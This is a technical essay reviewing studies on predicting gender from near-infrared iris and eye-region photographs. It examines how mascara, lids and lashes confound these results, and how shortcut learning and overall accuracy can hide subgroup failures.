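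Both values are smaller than the 10 points by which the mask-only network beat chance, but the results are compatible. Kuehlkamp and colleagues measured how well a network can predict gender from the mask alone, while the later study measured how much accuracy falls without it. A classifier without the mask can still use cues that partly overlap with it, such as the lashes that the software missed.

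### Training with and without women who wear makeup

The experiment with the largest effect changed which women were in the data. Kuehlkamp and colleagues trained one perceptron on everyone, a second on men and only the women without visible makeup, and a third on men and only the women with visible makeup. For the second and third, they randomly sampled as many photographs of men as there were of women, so that the network couldn't gain by favoring the larger group. They ran the experiment once with the normalized iris and once with the whole photograph of the eye, using raw pixel brightness as the input both times.

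The network trained on everyone was most accurate on women with makeup and least accurate on women without. This is the pattern a makeup shortcut would produce. There is no obvious reason a classifier using only iris texture would be more accurate on women wearing mascara.

When Kuehlkamp and colleagues left women with makeup out of training, accuracy on women without makeup improved, even though the network had fewer training examples. For whole-eye photographs, accuracy on men fell by almost the same amount, so the average of the two accuracies hardly changed. The network answered "woman" more often but was not much better at telling these women from men. The network trained on everyone had apparently treated the absence of makeup as a sign of a man, and so misclassified more of the women without it.

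When all the women in the training data wore makeup, overall accuracy reached 64 percent on the normalized iris and 88 percent on whole-eye photographs. When the data included everyone, perceptrons scored about 60 percent on the iris and 80 percent on the whole eye.

About 450 women in GFI wore makeup, so with an equal number of men, an accuracy of 64 percent has a standard error of about 1.6 points. The increase of three or four points is therefore suggestive but could partly be chance. At 88 percent accuracy, the standard error is about 1.1 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the eight-point increase. But that increase comes from whole-eye photographs, which include the lids, lashes and skin, so it shows the effect of makeup on the whole picture and is little evidence about iris texture.

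How to interpret the 88 percent also depends on who was in the test sets, which Kuehlkamp and colleagues do not state. If all the women in the tests wore makeup, a perfect makeup detector could have scored 100 percent, and an imperfect one could have scored 88. If the tests included women without makeup in the usual proportion, a network using makeup alone could not have scored much above 80 percent, so this one must have used something else as well.

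The first possibility seems more likely. In their follow-up study, Kuehlkamp and Bowyer kept all three groups in every test set, and the increase disappeared. With whole-eye photographs from GFI, a classifier scored 80.5 percent after training on everyone and 79.5 percent after training on only men and the women who wore makeup. The follow-up used a different classifier, so it can't settle what happened in 2017.

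If the 2017 tests did leave out women without makeup, part of the increase came from removing the group that was hardest to classify. Suppose the network trained on everyone correctly classified 82 percent of men, 90 percent of women with makeup and 60 percent of women without, for an overall accuracy of 80 percent. Testing it only on men and on women with makeup would raise that to 86 percent without retraining.

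This doesn't undermine the main finding that the accuracy of these classifiers depends on how many of the women wear makeup. A dataset in which most women wear it will make the task look easier. But we can't treat the difference between 80 and 88 percent as a measure of how much a network gains by learning from mascara.

### Fine texture, resolution and the type of network

Kuehlkamp and colleagues tested gender prediction on normalized iris images at six resolutions, from 40 by 240 pixels down to 2 by 30, and found that resolution made little difference to accuracy. At the lowest resolution, a single pixel covers half the width of the iris and 12 degrees of its circumference, which leaves almost no texture. If the classifiers relied on fine details of the iris, accuracy should have dropped. Changing the number and size of the perceptron's layers also had very little effect on accuracy.

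Kuehlkamp and colleagues also trained a network with three convolutional layers, which should be better suited to finding local patterns. They ran it on images of whole eyes and normalized irises at three resolutions each, with 20 random trials for each eye and resolution. The scores were virtually the same at every resolution. On whole eyes, the network did no better than a perceptron that used images of only 60 by 69 pixels. They concluded that the classifiers were relying on blobs large enough to show up in such a small image. Dark lashes, eyelids and the general brightness of the iris all fit this description.

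The experiment shows that these networks got no benefit from fine texture, but the texture may still contain information about gender. Each convolutional network had only about 1,200 training photographs of the left or right eye. A larger network, or one already trained on many other pictures, might find patterns that these missed. The low-resolution results also don't rule out coarse differences in the iris. For example, if men have more pits in the iris, its average brightness might be slightly different.

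Texture features gave mixed results. Gabor filters averaged 57 percent across all the wavelengths tested, a little worse than raw brightness. Kuehlkamp and colleagues suggest that the filters may have weakened the traces of lashes and mascara that helped the other classifiers. Another explanation they offer is that they chose filter settings that work well for recognizing individuals, which may suppress whatever men's irises have in common.

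Local binary patterns did best, with an average accuracy of 66 percent, plus or minus 2.7. The successful version counted the patterns separately in different patches of the iris and then joined the counts. Average brightness cannot directly explain this score, because the patterns record only relative brightness. But lashes and masks both have sharp edges, which could change the counts. Counting by patch also preserves some information about where the edges are.

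The last column below, calculated from the formula for the imaginary makeup detector, gives the share of photographs in which the detector would have to judge makeup correctly to match each of these scores.

| Input to the classifier | Accuracy on everyone (percent) | Correct makeup judgments needed for the same accuracy (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Normalized iris, Gabor filters | 57 | 62 |
| Occlusion mask only | About 60 | 67 |
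| Normalized iris, raw brightness | About 60 | 67 |
| Normalized iris, local binary patterns | 66 | 77 |
| Whole eye, raw brightness | About 80 | 100 |

Makeup alone could in principle explain every score from the normalized iris. It is unlikely to explain the full 80 percent score on whole eyes. A classifier that relied only on makeup would get every woman without it wrong, so it would have to detect makeup perfectly to reach 80 percent. The whole-eye classifiers probably also used other differences around the eye, such as the shape of the lids.

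Kuehlkamp and colleagues compared training with and without makeup only for raw brightness. They do not show whether local binary patterns also worked better on women with makeup, which would help most in explaining their best result from the iris, 66 percent. That result could come mostly from lashes, mostly from texture or from both.

"Gender-From-Iris or Gender-From-Mascara?" recommended that future datasets record who is wearing mascara and called for new datasets without any. A mascara-free dataset would remove that confound but would still contain lids and natural lashes, so researchers would also have to check whether a classifier could predict gender from the mask.

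## Whether the iris itself carries any gender signal

Two groups of researchers predicted gender with almost the same accuracy when they used the same kind of picture, although their results on how well the iris predicts gender appear to conflict. Kuehlkamp and Bowyer found that accuracy fell from 64 to 53 percent as they hid the parts of the iris that lids and lashes often cover. Bobeldyk and Ross reached about 79 percent with pictures they called "iris-only", but those pictures also contain lids and lashes.

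The experiments give strong evidence that the region around the eye differs between men and women even without makeup, and good evidence that makeup makes the difference easier to detect. The evidence that iris texture predicts gender is much weaker. In the most careful test, predictions based on what remained of the iris were only a few percentage points more accurate than chance.

### How much makeup adds to the accuracy

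Kuehlkamp and Bowyer built a larger dataset with makeup labels, GFI-C, from photographs that Notre Dame took with one model of iris camera between 2008 and 2016. It contains 6,240 photographs of 2,005 people. Annotators chose the sharpest and least obstructed pictures of each person. For each eye of every woman, they looked for one picture with makeup and one without, but found both for only 143 of the 1,023 women. Of the rest, 562 appear only with makeup and 318 only without. None of the 982 men wore makeup.

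The researchers randomly split the photographs 30 times, using about 80 percent for training and never putting the same person in both the training and test sets. They varied which women were in the training data but always tested on men, women with makeup and women without makeup.

They also compared three kinds of classifier. The first used 18 simple measurements, such as the size and position of the iris and pupil, the sharpness of the picture and the average brightness of the iris. The second used VGGNet-16, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. The network turned each picture into 4,096 numbers, and a linear support vector machine learned to predict gender from them. For the third, they kept the network's convolutional layers fixed and retrained the remaining layers on GFI-C. The table gives the average accuracies in percent.

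| Women in the training data | Iris, simple measurements | Iris, VGG features | Iris, retrained VGG | Whole eye, VGG features | Whole eye, retrained VGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 61.2 | 61.6 | 63.4 | 79.8 | 80.8 |
| Only those without visible makeup | 58.1 | 57.1 | 56.3 | 72.8 | 69.0 |
| Only those with visible makeup | 59.9 | 62.5 | 61.6 | 79.2 | 77.5 |

With VGG features and the linear classifier, leaving women with makeup out of training lowered accuracy by 7 points on whole-eye pictures and 4.5 points on the normalized iris. Leaving out women without makeup made almost no difference. The older GFI dataset shows the same pattern, with accuracy falling from 80.5 to 75.1 percent on whole-eye pictures and from 60.0 to 55.1 percent on the normalized iris. This is only a partial replication, because both datasets come from Notre Dame and may include many of the same people.

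Kuehlkamp and Bowyer conclude that makeup helps the classifiers. However, their design leaves room for two other explanations of the drop.

The training sets may also have differed in size. GFI-C has 1,402 photographs of women with makeup and 914 without. If the researchers used all of these, with equal numbers of photographs of men, they trained on roughly 3,700 photographs when they included all the women, 2,200 when they included only women with makeup, and 1,500 when they included only women without it.

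*Attribute Prediction from Near Infrared Iris and Ocular Images*, Bobeldyk's 2019 doctoral dissertation, gives a rough idea of how much training set size matters. In two experiments with whole-eye pictures, accuracy rose by 1.3 and 1.8 points when the classifier was trained on all the available people instead of 60 percent of them. If equal percentage increases in training data produce equal gains in accuracy, going from 1,500 to 3,700 photographs would add about 3 points, and going from 1,500 to 2,200 would add a little over 1. The corresponding differences in GFI-C are 7 and 6.4 points. Training set size therefore probably explains less than half of the drop, although the two studies used different classifiers, and some classifiers need more data than others.

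The other explanation is that the classifier was trained without any women who wore makeup but was tested on some, and mascara could have caused it to misclassify them. In a test set with equal numbers of men and women, women with makeup would account for about 30 percent of the photographs, so a 23-point fall in accuracy on that group could produce the whole 7-point drop. The experiment would then show that makeup disrupts a classifier trained without it, rather than that makeup gives a classifier useful information.

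Training only on women with makeup creates the opposite mismatch, but it barely reduced accuracy. This is some evidence against unfamiliarity as the explanation, though not decisive. In the 2017 experiments, classifiers trained on everyone already did worst on women without makeup, so there may have been little accuracy left to lose on that group. Separate accuracies for the three groups would help resolve this, but Kuehlkamp and Bowyer report only overall accuracy.

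They also trained classifiers on the women who had pictures both with and without makeup, along with men who had two pictures each. Although this was the smallest training set, the retrained network's accuracies were similar to those it reached with the larger makeup-free set, which suggests that the makeup compensated for some of the missing data. A more direct test would be to run a fixed classifier on both pictures of each of these women and count how often its prediction changed, but the paper does not report this.

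Makeup very probably raised the accuracy. The 2017 experiments also suggest this, and neither alternative easily explains the whole pattern. But the 7-point drop is an uncertain measure of how much makeup contributed, because the smaller training set probably caused part of the drop.

### What the eye region shows without makeup

The classifier scored 72.8 percent on whole-eye pictures after training on men and women without visible makeup. It could not have learned to use makeup that was absent from its training pictures, so the score indicates that the eye region differs between men and women in other ways. Annotators may have missed some light mascara, but they would have had to miss a lot of it to explain such a high score.

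The 72.8 percent figure comes from a test that included women with and without makeup, so the accuracy on women without makeup could be higher or lower. If the classifier had learned that women's natural lashes look slightly darker or longer than men's, mascara would exaggerate that difference and might make women with makeup easier to classify than the women it had trained on. Mascara might equally have made them harder to classify.

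Bobeldyk and Ross provide further evidence with a classifier trained at another university. Their photographs of 1,096 people came from West Virginia University. They described each picture with binarized statistical image features (BSIF), a method that applies a set of small filters around every pixel and records only whether each response is positive, so eight filters give each pixel an eight-bit code. They divided each picture into 20-by-20-pixel blocks, counted how often each code occurred in each block, and gave the counts to a support vector machine.

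This classifier was right about 86 percent of the time on new people from West Virginia. Without retraining, it was right for 84.4 percent of left eyes and 84.3 percent of right eyes in GFI. Bobeldyk and Ross conclude that it had learned more than the peculiarities of one dataset.

This result doesn't rule out makeup, because women probably wore it at West Virginia as well as at Notre Dame. A classifier that learned to detect mascara in West Virginia would still find it at Notre Dame. The test excludes only cues that differ between the two places. Even the equipment overlapped, since one of the three cameras used in West Virginia was an LG 4000, the model Notre Dame used for GFI.

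A classifier using only makeup could score at most 80 percent on GFI. For it to reach 84.4 percent, about 69 percent of the women would have to be wearing makeup, rather than the 60 percent the annotators found. The annotators would then have missed makeup in more than a fifth of the women's photographs they labeled makeup-free, and the classifier would have to detect it in every case. It is much more likely that the classifier also used other differences around the eye.

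Bobeldyk and Ross got lower accuracy, between 72 and 78 percent, on two other Notre Dame datasets. Researchers had collected these to study contact lenses, and Bobeldyk and Ross used only the pictures without lenses. They suggest that accuracy was lower because these datasets have more photographs per person. Repeated photographs make a score less certain, but they don't by themselves lower it. The datasets include only 175 and 76 people, so a few people whom the classifier consistently got wrong could have moved the scores by several points.

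Eyebrows are one likely source of gender information other than makeup. In *CNN-based gender classification in near-infrared periocular images*, Manyala, Cholakkal and Anand (2019) cropped the eye region from near-infrared photographs of whole faces. According to Kuehlkamp and Bowyer, this network scored 86 to 97 percent on three small datasets. Accuracy was 80 to 84 percent without the eyebrows and 80 to 95 percent with the eyebrows alone. These results could reflect grooming as well as anatomy, since people pluck, shape and darken their eyebrows. Eyebrows probably matter less in GFI, because iris cameras photograph the eye from closer.

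Other cameras also capture enough of the eye region to predict gender. Tapia, Rathgeb and Busch (2018), in *Sex-Prediction from Periocular Images across Multiple Sensors and Spectra*, combined five near-infrared datasets and reached 80.9 percent accuracy on photographs held back from training. Two thirds of those photographs showed men, so guessing "male" every time would have been right 67 percent of the time. Accuracy on photographs taken in visible light was 85.9 percent, but this result is harder to interpret because men made up 81 percent of that test set.

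Of these studies, only the one by Kuehlkamp and Bowyer separates women with makeup from women without. Together, the studies still make it unlikely that makeup is the only visible difference between men and women around the eye.

### What an "iris-only" picture contains

Bobeldyk and Ross compared three versions of their West Virginia pictures: the whole eye region, a square around the iris (which they called "iris-only"), and the whole region with that square blacked out. They had made a similar comparison in 2016 with 3,314 photographs of 1,083 people, and had also tested the normalized iris. The table shows approximate accuracies for both studies, with left-eye figures where the studies report each eye separately.

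| Part of the picture | 2016 study (percent) | Later study (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole eye region | 86 | 86 |
| Eye region with the square removed | 83 | 82 |
| "Iris-only" square | 73 | 79 |
| Normalized iris | 65 | Not reported |

The square is as wide as the iris. A circle fills only 79 percent of the square around it, so at least a fifth of the picture lies outside the iris. The pupil takes up some of the rest, and lids and lashes often hang over the top. Bobeldyk states that no masking removed the lids or lashes. Kuehlkamp and Bowyer object that such a picture is not iris-only, and the objection is sound. (They also give its accuracy as about 89 percent, but that is the figure for predicting race. The figure for gender is 79 percent.)

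In the 2016 study, accuracy was about 65 percent on the normalized iris, which excludes the corners of the square. Kuehlkamp and colleagues scored 66 percent in 2017 with local binary patterns, and Kuehlkamp and Bowyer later scored 64.2 percent with a neural network on unmasked normalized irises. The results agree closely even though the photographs and classifiers were different. The reason accuracy is lower on the normalized iris than on the square remains in dispute.

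Bobeldyk suggests that unrolling the iris throws away useful detail. The square image measured 240 by 240 pixels, while the unrolled, or normalized, iris had 20 rows and 240 columns. In another test on one of the contact-lens datasets, accuracy rose from 66.2 to 70.3 percent when the normalized iris had 30 rows and 360 columns. Some of the drop in accuracy after unrolling may therefore come from coarse sampling.

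This doesn't show that the lost detail was iris texture. Finer sampling also sharpens the image of any lash that crosses the iris, and the square contains more lashes. The dataset was also small, with at most 175 people.

In the 2016 data, the classifier that used the square and the one that used everything outside it were both wrong on 8.6 percent of left-eye photographs. If their errors had been independent, they would both have been wrong on only 4.7 percent. They may have relied partly on the same cue, such as lashes that extend across both parts of the picture, but the overlap may also exist because some people have both atypical irises and atypical lids.

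### Hiding the parts that lashes can cover

Kuehlkamp and Bowyer tried to remove lids and lashes without leaving their outline in the image, because the 2017 experiments had found that the shape of an ordinary occlusion mask can itself reveal gender. They combined the masks of all the photographs into a map showing how often each position in the normalized iris was uncovered. They then chose a cutoff and blacked out the same positions in every picture, so a classifier could learn nothing about an individual from the mask's shape.

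A VGG-type network reached 64.2 percent accuracy with no positions hidden. Accuracy fell to 56.8 percent when the network received only the positions that were uncovered in more than 70 percent of photographs, and to 53.4 percent when it received only those uncovered in more than 99 percent.

The paper describes the middle condition in two incompatible ways. One sentence says that the researchers hid pixels with a more than 70 percent chance of being covered, which would keep every position visible in at least 30 percent of photographs. But the cutoffs apply to maps of the probability of not being covered, and a caption for the same region gives a non-occlusion probability above 70 percent. The mask was therefore almost certainly much stricter, keeping only positions visible in more than 70 percent of photographs. The results at either end, 64.2 and 53.4 percent, don't depend on which description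 is right.

A smaller picture usually contains less information, so accuracy might have fallen whichever part of the image the researchers hid. To check this, they trained a network on a region about as large as the 70 percent region, but where iris was least likely to be visible. This network was more accurate than the one trained on the iris region, so an area that small was evidently enough to predict gender better if it included the surroundings of the iris.

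The mask hid iris as well as lashes, because a position that is covered in 40 percent of photographs shows iris in the other 60 percent. Hiding that iris texture could have caused some of the loss in accuracy. Masking an equally large part of the iris that lashes rarely reach would have tested this. If accuracy fell much less with that mask, the lids and lashes would almost certainly be the cause of the larger drop.

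The remaining 53.4 percent accuracy is low, but it may not be due to chance. Over 30 splits, nearly everyone in GFI-C would have appeared in a test set. For about 2,000 people, the standard error is at most about 1.1 points, so the result is about three standard errors above 50 percent. It could reflect a small difference in iris texture, or it could come from lashes that the segmentation software missed, since those positions would have been counted as uncovered when the researchers made the map.

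Iris anatomy could carry a small gender signal. A classifier using the difference in Fuchs' crypts that Edwards and colleagues measured could be at most 57 to 59 percent accurate, and a network might detect only part of that difference. The masking result is compatible with a signal of that size, but it doesn't show that crypts or any other feature of the iris produced the result.

The 18 simple measurements are another reason to doubt that texture contributed much. They include brightness, position and size, but nothing that describes the pattern of the iris. Predictions from them were 61.2 percent accurate on GFI-C, compared with 61.6 percent for VGG's 4,096 features. Retraining VGG added less than 2 points. If VGG had picked up useful texture, it should have been noticeably more accurate than the simple measurements.

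None of the 18 measurements was very informative alone. The best one for telling men from women had an equal error rate within 7 points of the 50 percent expected from guessing. The best one for telling pictures with makeup from pictures without it was how high the iris sat in the picture, at 10 points from guessing. That position is neither makeup nor texture, and might depend on how people of different heights stood in front of the camera. Removing mascara from a dataset would not remove a cue like this.

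### Blurred, tiny and blacked-out irises

Iris texture is mostly fine detail, so blurring a picture should make a classifier that depends on it less accurate. Bobeldyk and Ross trained their classifier on sharp pictures of the whole eye region and tested it on ones blurred with a Gaussian filter, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbors. The filter's width, σ, ranged from 2 to 10 pixels, in pictures where the iris was 240 pixels across.

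| Blur (σ, in pixels) | Gender accuracy (percent) | Race accuracy (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.9 | 89.8 |
| 2 | 83.1 | 83.1 |
| 4 | 78.6 | 64.8 |
| 6 | 75.3 | 60.3 |
| 8 | 73.1 | 58.4 |
| 10 | 70.8 | 57.2 |

A blur of this kind reduces the contrast of a regular ripple of wavelength λ by the factor

exp(−2π²σ²/λ²)

A Gaussian blur with σ = 10 pixels leaves less than 1 percent of the contrast in patterns that repeat every 20 pixels, but more than half in patterns that repeat every 60. It removes individual lashes and the fine pattern of the iris, while a dark band of lashes or the outline of the lids remains visible. Gender accuracy on the blurred images was still 70.8 percent, and it might have been higher if the classifier had also been trained on blurred images.

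Bobeldyk and Ross infer that the cues for race are finer than those for gender, and their comparison of regions fits this. For race, the square around the iris gave 88.9 percent accuracy on left eyes, against 82.6 percent for the picture without that square, whereas for gender the surroundings gave the better result. Since the race result shows that BSIF can extract useful information from the square, its weaker performance there on gender suggests that the square holds less information about gender, though the square includes eyelids as well as the iris in both cases.

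Bobeldyk and Ross (2019), in *Predicting Soft Biometric Attributes from 30 Pixels*, went further by shrinking the whole picture. At 5 by 6 pixels, the iris is only three or four pixels wide, too few to preserve any pattern within it. The dissertation reports that a small convolutional network predicted gender from these pictures with about 75 percent accuracy, and about 77 percent after Bobeldyk adjusted its design. At 2 by 3 pixels it scored about 69 percent. With a single pixel, which amounts to the picture's average brightness, it scored 54 to 55 percent.

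The same kind of network scored only 71 percent on full-size left-eye pictures. Larger pictures require a network with more weights, and Bobeldyk suggests that there were too few photographs to train it well. Extra detail did help the BSIF classifier, which scored 72 percent at 5 by 6 pixels and 85 percent at full size. That detail could be in the lids, the lashes or the iris.

Bobeldyk took a network trained on tiny West Virginia pictures and tested it on the larger contact-lens dataset. More than a third of the left-eye pictures in that dataset show cosmetic lenses with a printed pattern that covers much of the iris. The network was right 81.3 percent of the time for left eyes and 72.1 percent for right eyes. The dataset includes so few people that the difference between the eyes is hard to interpret, but both scores show that a classifier can predict gender well without iris texture.

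Viedma, Tapia and colleagues (2019), in *Relevant features for Gender Classification in NIR Periocular Images*, tested how much accuracy the iris adds to the rest of the eye region. They used photographs of about 950 people from Notre Dame and hid the iris with a circular black mask. They tested features based on brightness, local binary patterns and the direction of edges. The best accuracy was 82.8 percent for the left eye and 85.7 percent for the right with the iris visible, and 80.0 and 84.3 percent with it hidden.

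They found no statistically significant difference and concluded that the iris doesn't improve gender prediction. That conclusion is too strong, because they tested on about 380 people. Each score therefore has a standard error of nearly 2 points, and they could easily have missed a real contribution of 2 or 3 points. The effect of hiding the iris also varied with the method. Accuracy for the left eye fell by 8 points with one edge-based description of the image, while accuracy for the right eye rose by 4 points with local binary patterns at several scales.

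Viedma and colleagues also tested their classifiers on people from other universities. The most useful comparison uses photographs of 135 people at Universidad Andrés Bello in Chile, about half of them women. The best scores for the right eye were 82.3 percent with the iris visible and 83.3 percent with it hidden. Scores on a dataset from Tehran were around 85 percent, but 84 percent of its photographs show men, so a classifier that always answered "man" would score almost as well.

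They reached their highest accuracy, 89.2 percent, by ranking the features by importance and keeping only the top 4,900. They tried several cutoffs and reported the most accurate one, which tends to inflate the result. The selected features lay mostly outside the iris, but they illustrate this with a photograph of one woman, which can't show whether the classifier was using her lids, her natural lashes or mascara.

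Even a perfect blackout experiment would show only whether a classifier needs the iris, and the results show that it doesn't. The iris could still carry a gender signal. If the iris and the lids both indicated gender, mostly for the same people, hiding the iris would barely reduce accuracy because the classifier could use the lids. Kuehlkamp and Bowyer's masking experiments test more directly whether the iris is enough on its own, and the accuracy of their networks was close to chance. They trained those networks on a few thousand photographs at most, so a larger dataset might still reveal a texture difference that the networks missed.

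### How later work uses the word "iris"

The argument over "iris-only" pictures has had little effect on how some later papers describe their data. *Comparison of KNN and CNN Algorithms for Gender Classification* (Wicaksono and Shidiq, 2024) refers to "eye images" in its full title and "iris images" in its abstract. A reader who saw only the abstract could take the results as evidence about the iris.

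Hasan and Ramadhan's (2022) survey, *A Study of Gender Classification Techniques Based on Iris Images*, gives several reasons for using the iris. The iris stays nearly constant throughout life, a camera can photograph it without touching the person, and good software already exists to segment and encode it. These are good reasons to use the iris to identify people, but they don't show that men's and women's irises look different.

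## Why training picks up the confound, and why overall accuracy hides it

A classifier that only detects makeup can score as well overall as one that also uses other differences between men and women. In a dataset like GFI, suppose there are equal numbers of men and women, and 60 percent of the women and none of the men wear makeup. The perfect makeup detector from the earlier example labels everyone with makeup "woman" and everyone else "man", so its accuracy is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 80 percent.

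A mixed classifier would also answer "woman" whenever there is makeup, but for everyone else it would rely on another cue that is right 70 percent of the time. Its overall accuracy would be 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.7) = 79 percent.

| Group | Share of photographs (percent) | Makeup rule (percent right) | Mixed classifier (percent right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 50 | 100 | 70 |
| Women with makeup | 30 | 100 | 100 |
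| Women without makeup | 20 | 0 | 70 |
| Everyone | 100 | 80 | 79 |

The first three rows give the accuracy within each group, or subgroup accuracy. Overall accuracy is the average of these, weighted by each group's share of the photographs. With 300 test photographs, its standard error is about 2.3 points, which is too large to tell the two classifiers apart by their overall scores. But about 60 of those photographs would show women without makeup, and the makeup rule would classify none of them correctly, while the mixed classifier would get about 42 right.

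Reporting accuracy separately for men and women helps less. The makeup rule correctly classifies 100 percent of men and 60 percent of women, but a classifier that ignores makeup and answers "man" too often can get the same results. Of the six earlier studies that Kuehlkamp and colleagues compared, only the two by Tapia and colleagues reported accuracy by gender, and none took makeup into account.

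The makeup rule's score also depends on how many of the women in the dataset wear makeup. If a share p of them do, the rule scores 0.5 + 0.5p, while the mixed classifier scores 0.7 + 0.15p. When every woman wears makeup, the rule scores 100 percent and the mixed classifier 85. When 30 percent do, the rule drops to 65 percent and the mixed classifier only to 74.5. When none do, the rule scores 50 percent, which is no better than guessing.

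Real classifiers that use the whole eye also score about 80 percent, but the makeup-only rule can't explain the 72.8 percent that Kuehlkamp and Bowyer measured after training on images without visible makeup. Fewer than 60 percent of the women in their test sets may have worn makeup, because they say they balanced the number of people in each group. If that means equal numbers of women with and without makeup, the rule could score at most 75 percent, less than the 79.8 percent they measured after training on everyone.

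### Worst-group accuracy

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, judged classifiers by what they call worst-group accuracy. They formed a group from each combination of label and confound, measured accuracy in each group, and took the lowest. Worst-group accuracy is 0 percent for the makeup rule and 70 percent for the mixed classifier.

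Gender and makeup together define four possible groups, but GFI contains only three because no man in it wears makeup. The makeup rule would misclassify every man with makeup, and no test on GFI could reveal this. Worst-group accuracy also requires labels for the confound. If the researchers had recorded only gender, the lowest group accuracy they could compute for the makeup rule would be the 60 percent for women.

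Worst-group accuracy is also noisier than overall accuracy, since the worst group is often small. For 60 women and an accuracy of 70 percent, the standard error is about 6 points, which is still small enough to distinguish 70 percent from 0.

### When the shortcut is the best rule for the training data

Ordinary training adjusts a classifier to reduce its average error on the training photographs. In the example, that favors the makeup rule, which scores a point higher than the mixed classifier.

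This happens because the absence of makeup is also informative. When 60 percent of women wear makeup, answering "man" for everyone without it is right 71 percent of the time, so another cue that is right only 70 percent of the time isn't reliable enough to justify changing that answer. In general, a yes-or-no cue improves the overall score only if it is right more than 1/(2 − p) of the time, where p is the share of women who wear makeup. If only 20 percent do, the threshold falls to 56 percent.

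Iris texture might well fall below this threshold. The difference in Fuchs' crypts allows an accuracy of at most 57 to 59 percent, so a classifier trained on a dataset like GFI could do best overall by ignoring crypts, even if it could count them perfectly. A graded cue could still help in the few photographs where it is very strong. This is another reason why a classifier that ignores iris texture is only weak evidence that the texture contains no signal.

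### Cues that are easy to extract

Neural networks extract some cues much more easily than others, which the discussion so far has ignored. They rely on the easier cues more than those cues' accuracy justifies.

Part of the explanation is how training adjusts the network's weights. They start out arbitrary, and each training photograph pulls them toward values that make the right answer more probable. Under the usual measure of error, the pull on the network's output is one minus the probability the network already gives the right answer. The pull is 0.5 at the start, when the network is guessing, and only 0.05 once that probability reaches 95 percent. An easily extracted cue can bring most photographs to that point early, leaving little pull toward learning anything else from them.

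Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate two properties of a cue. Predictivity is how often the cue indicates the right label, and availability is how easily a network can extract the cue from the input. To vary the two independently, they generated data from two hidden numbers, each linked to the label with a chosen reliability, and mixed both into a list of 100 input values. They made one cue more available by scaling up its contribution to the input. Networks with a hidden layer of nonlinear units relied on the more available cue more than an ideal classifier would. If it was available enough, they relied on it more than on a cue that predicted the label better. This bias was greater in deeper networks, and there was little of it in purely linear models.

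They also derived a formula for a simplified, very wide network with one hidden layer. The network's output is more sensitive to whichever cue has the larger value of

a · μ

where a is the strength of the cue in the input and μ measures how far apart the cue sets the two classes. A cue that is right 90 percent of the time has a μ of about 1.28, and one that is right 60 percent of the time has a μ of about 0.25. By this formula, the worse cue dominates once it is a little more than five times as strong in the input. The derivation involves several approximations, so the factor of five is only a guide.

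In pictures, size can make a cue more available. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, on images of a circle and a square in which each shape's color indicated the label. When the circle was four times as large as the square, the network was biased toward the circle even when the square's color was more reliable.

Mascara is probably an easier cue for a network to pick up than a pit in the iris. Mascara changes the average brightness of the picture, which a network can compute by giving every pixel the same weight. A pit is small and can appear anywhere around the pupil.

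### Experiments with competing cues

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, tested what happens when a simple cue and a complex one each predict the class perfectly. They stacked a handwritten digit on top of a small color photograph, always pairing a 0 with a car in one class and a 1 with a truck in the other. They trained four kinds of convolutional network on 50,000 of these images.

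All four networks reached 100 percent accuracy. Shah and colleagues then replaced either the vehicle half or the digit half of each test image with the same half of a randomly chosen image. Replacing the vehicles did not change the networks' output, while replacing the digits made the output unrelated to the label. The networks had ignored the vehicles, although one of the four designs could tell cars from trucks with 95.4 percent accuracy given only the photographs. Shah and colleagues call this preference for simple cues "simplicity bias."

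The bias can lower even ordinary test accuracy. In another experiment, on artificial data, networks could use a simple cue that was right 95 percent of the time and several complex cues that were always right. The networks used only the simple cue and scored about 95 percent. With that cue removed, the same kinds of network scored 100 percent.

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) compared four cues at once in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, using images of simple figures that varied in color, size, shape and orientation. In the training images, each of the three classes had its own color, size, shape and orientation, so any one of these cues was enough to classify every image correctly. In the test images, the cues occurred in all combinations, and the researchers counted how often the network's answer matched each one.

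All three kinds of network tested gave answers that matched the color almost 100 percent of the time. In two of them, the answers matched the other cues only a third of the time, as expected by chance. The third, a convolutional network, also made some use of size, shape and orientation, in that order. The ranking barely changed over ten runs from different starting weights.

To test whether simplicity could explain the ranking, Scimeca and colleagues looked for the smallest network that could learn each cue to within 1 percent error on the training data. Color needed about 1,200 weights, size 4,600 and shape 17,600, while even 273,000 weights were not enough for orientation. They argue that training is more likely to end at a simple rule because far more settings of a network's weights produce a simple rule than a complex one. As evidence, they took networks that used shape, size or orientation,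 shifted their weights and retrained them on the images where all the cues agreed. With larger shifts, the networks increasingly switched to color.

When color was removed as a cue, size became the dominant one. Removing mascara from an iris dataset could similarly lead classifiers to rely more on eyelid shape or natural lash length.

These experiments use artificial images, but researchers have found a similar pattern in scientific imaging. *Anatomy of a failure* (2026) compared networks trained on infrared images with networks trained on images of stained tissue. Both relied first on simple cues such as color or its infrared equivalent. On harder samples, the stained-tissue networks relied more on texture and other cues, while the infrared networks changed little or not at all.

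### How large the gap can be

The standard benchmark for this problem is Waterbirds, which Sagawa and colleagues made by placing birds cut from photographs onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. About 95 percent of the training images show a waterbird on water or a landbird on land, so the background is a confound. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

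Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18, in the ordinary way. Its accuracy was 97.3 percent on average and 60.0 percent in the worst group. The gap was wider on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, where the task was to tell blond from dark hair and gender was the confound. Average accuracy there was 94.8 percent, and worst-group accuracy was 41.1 percent. Blond men made up fewer than 1 percent of the training images.

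Average accuracy hides the failure because the affected group is so small. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2 percent of the training images, and the average weights each group by its share of those images, so misclassifying 40 percent of them would lower average accuracy by only half a percentage point. In GFI, women without makeup are 20 percent of the photographs, so a failure on them would lower the average more, but researchers would notice it only if they knew a better score was possible.

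Checking accuracy on the training images would not have exposed the problem, because the network classified every group of birds in them with 100 percent accuracy, including the 56 waterbirds on land. It had presumably memorized details of those 56 images, since it often misclassified new images of waterbirds on land.

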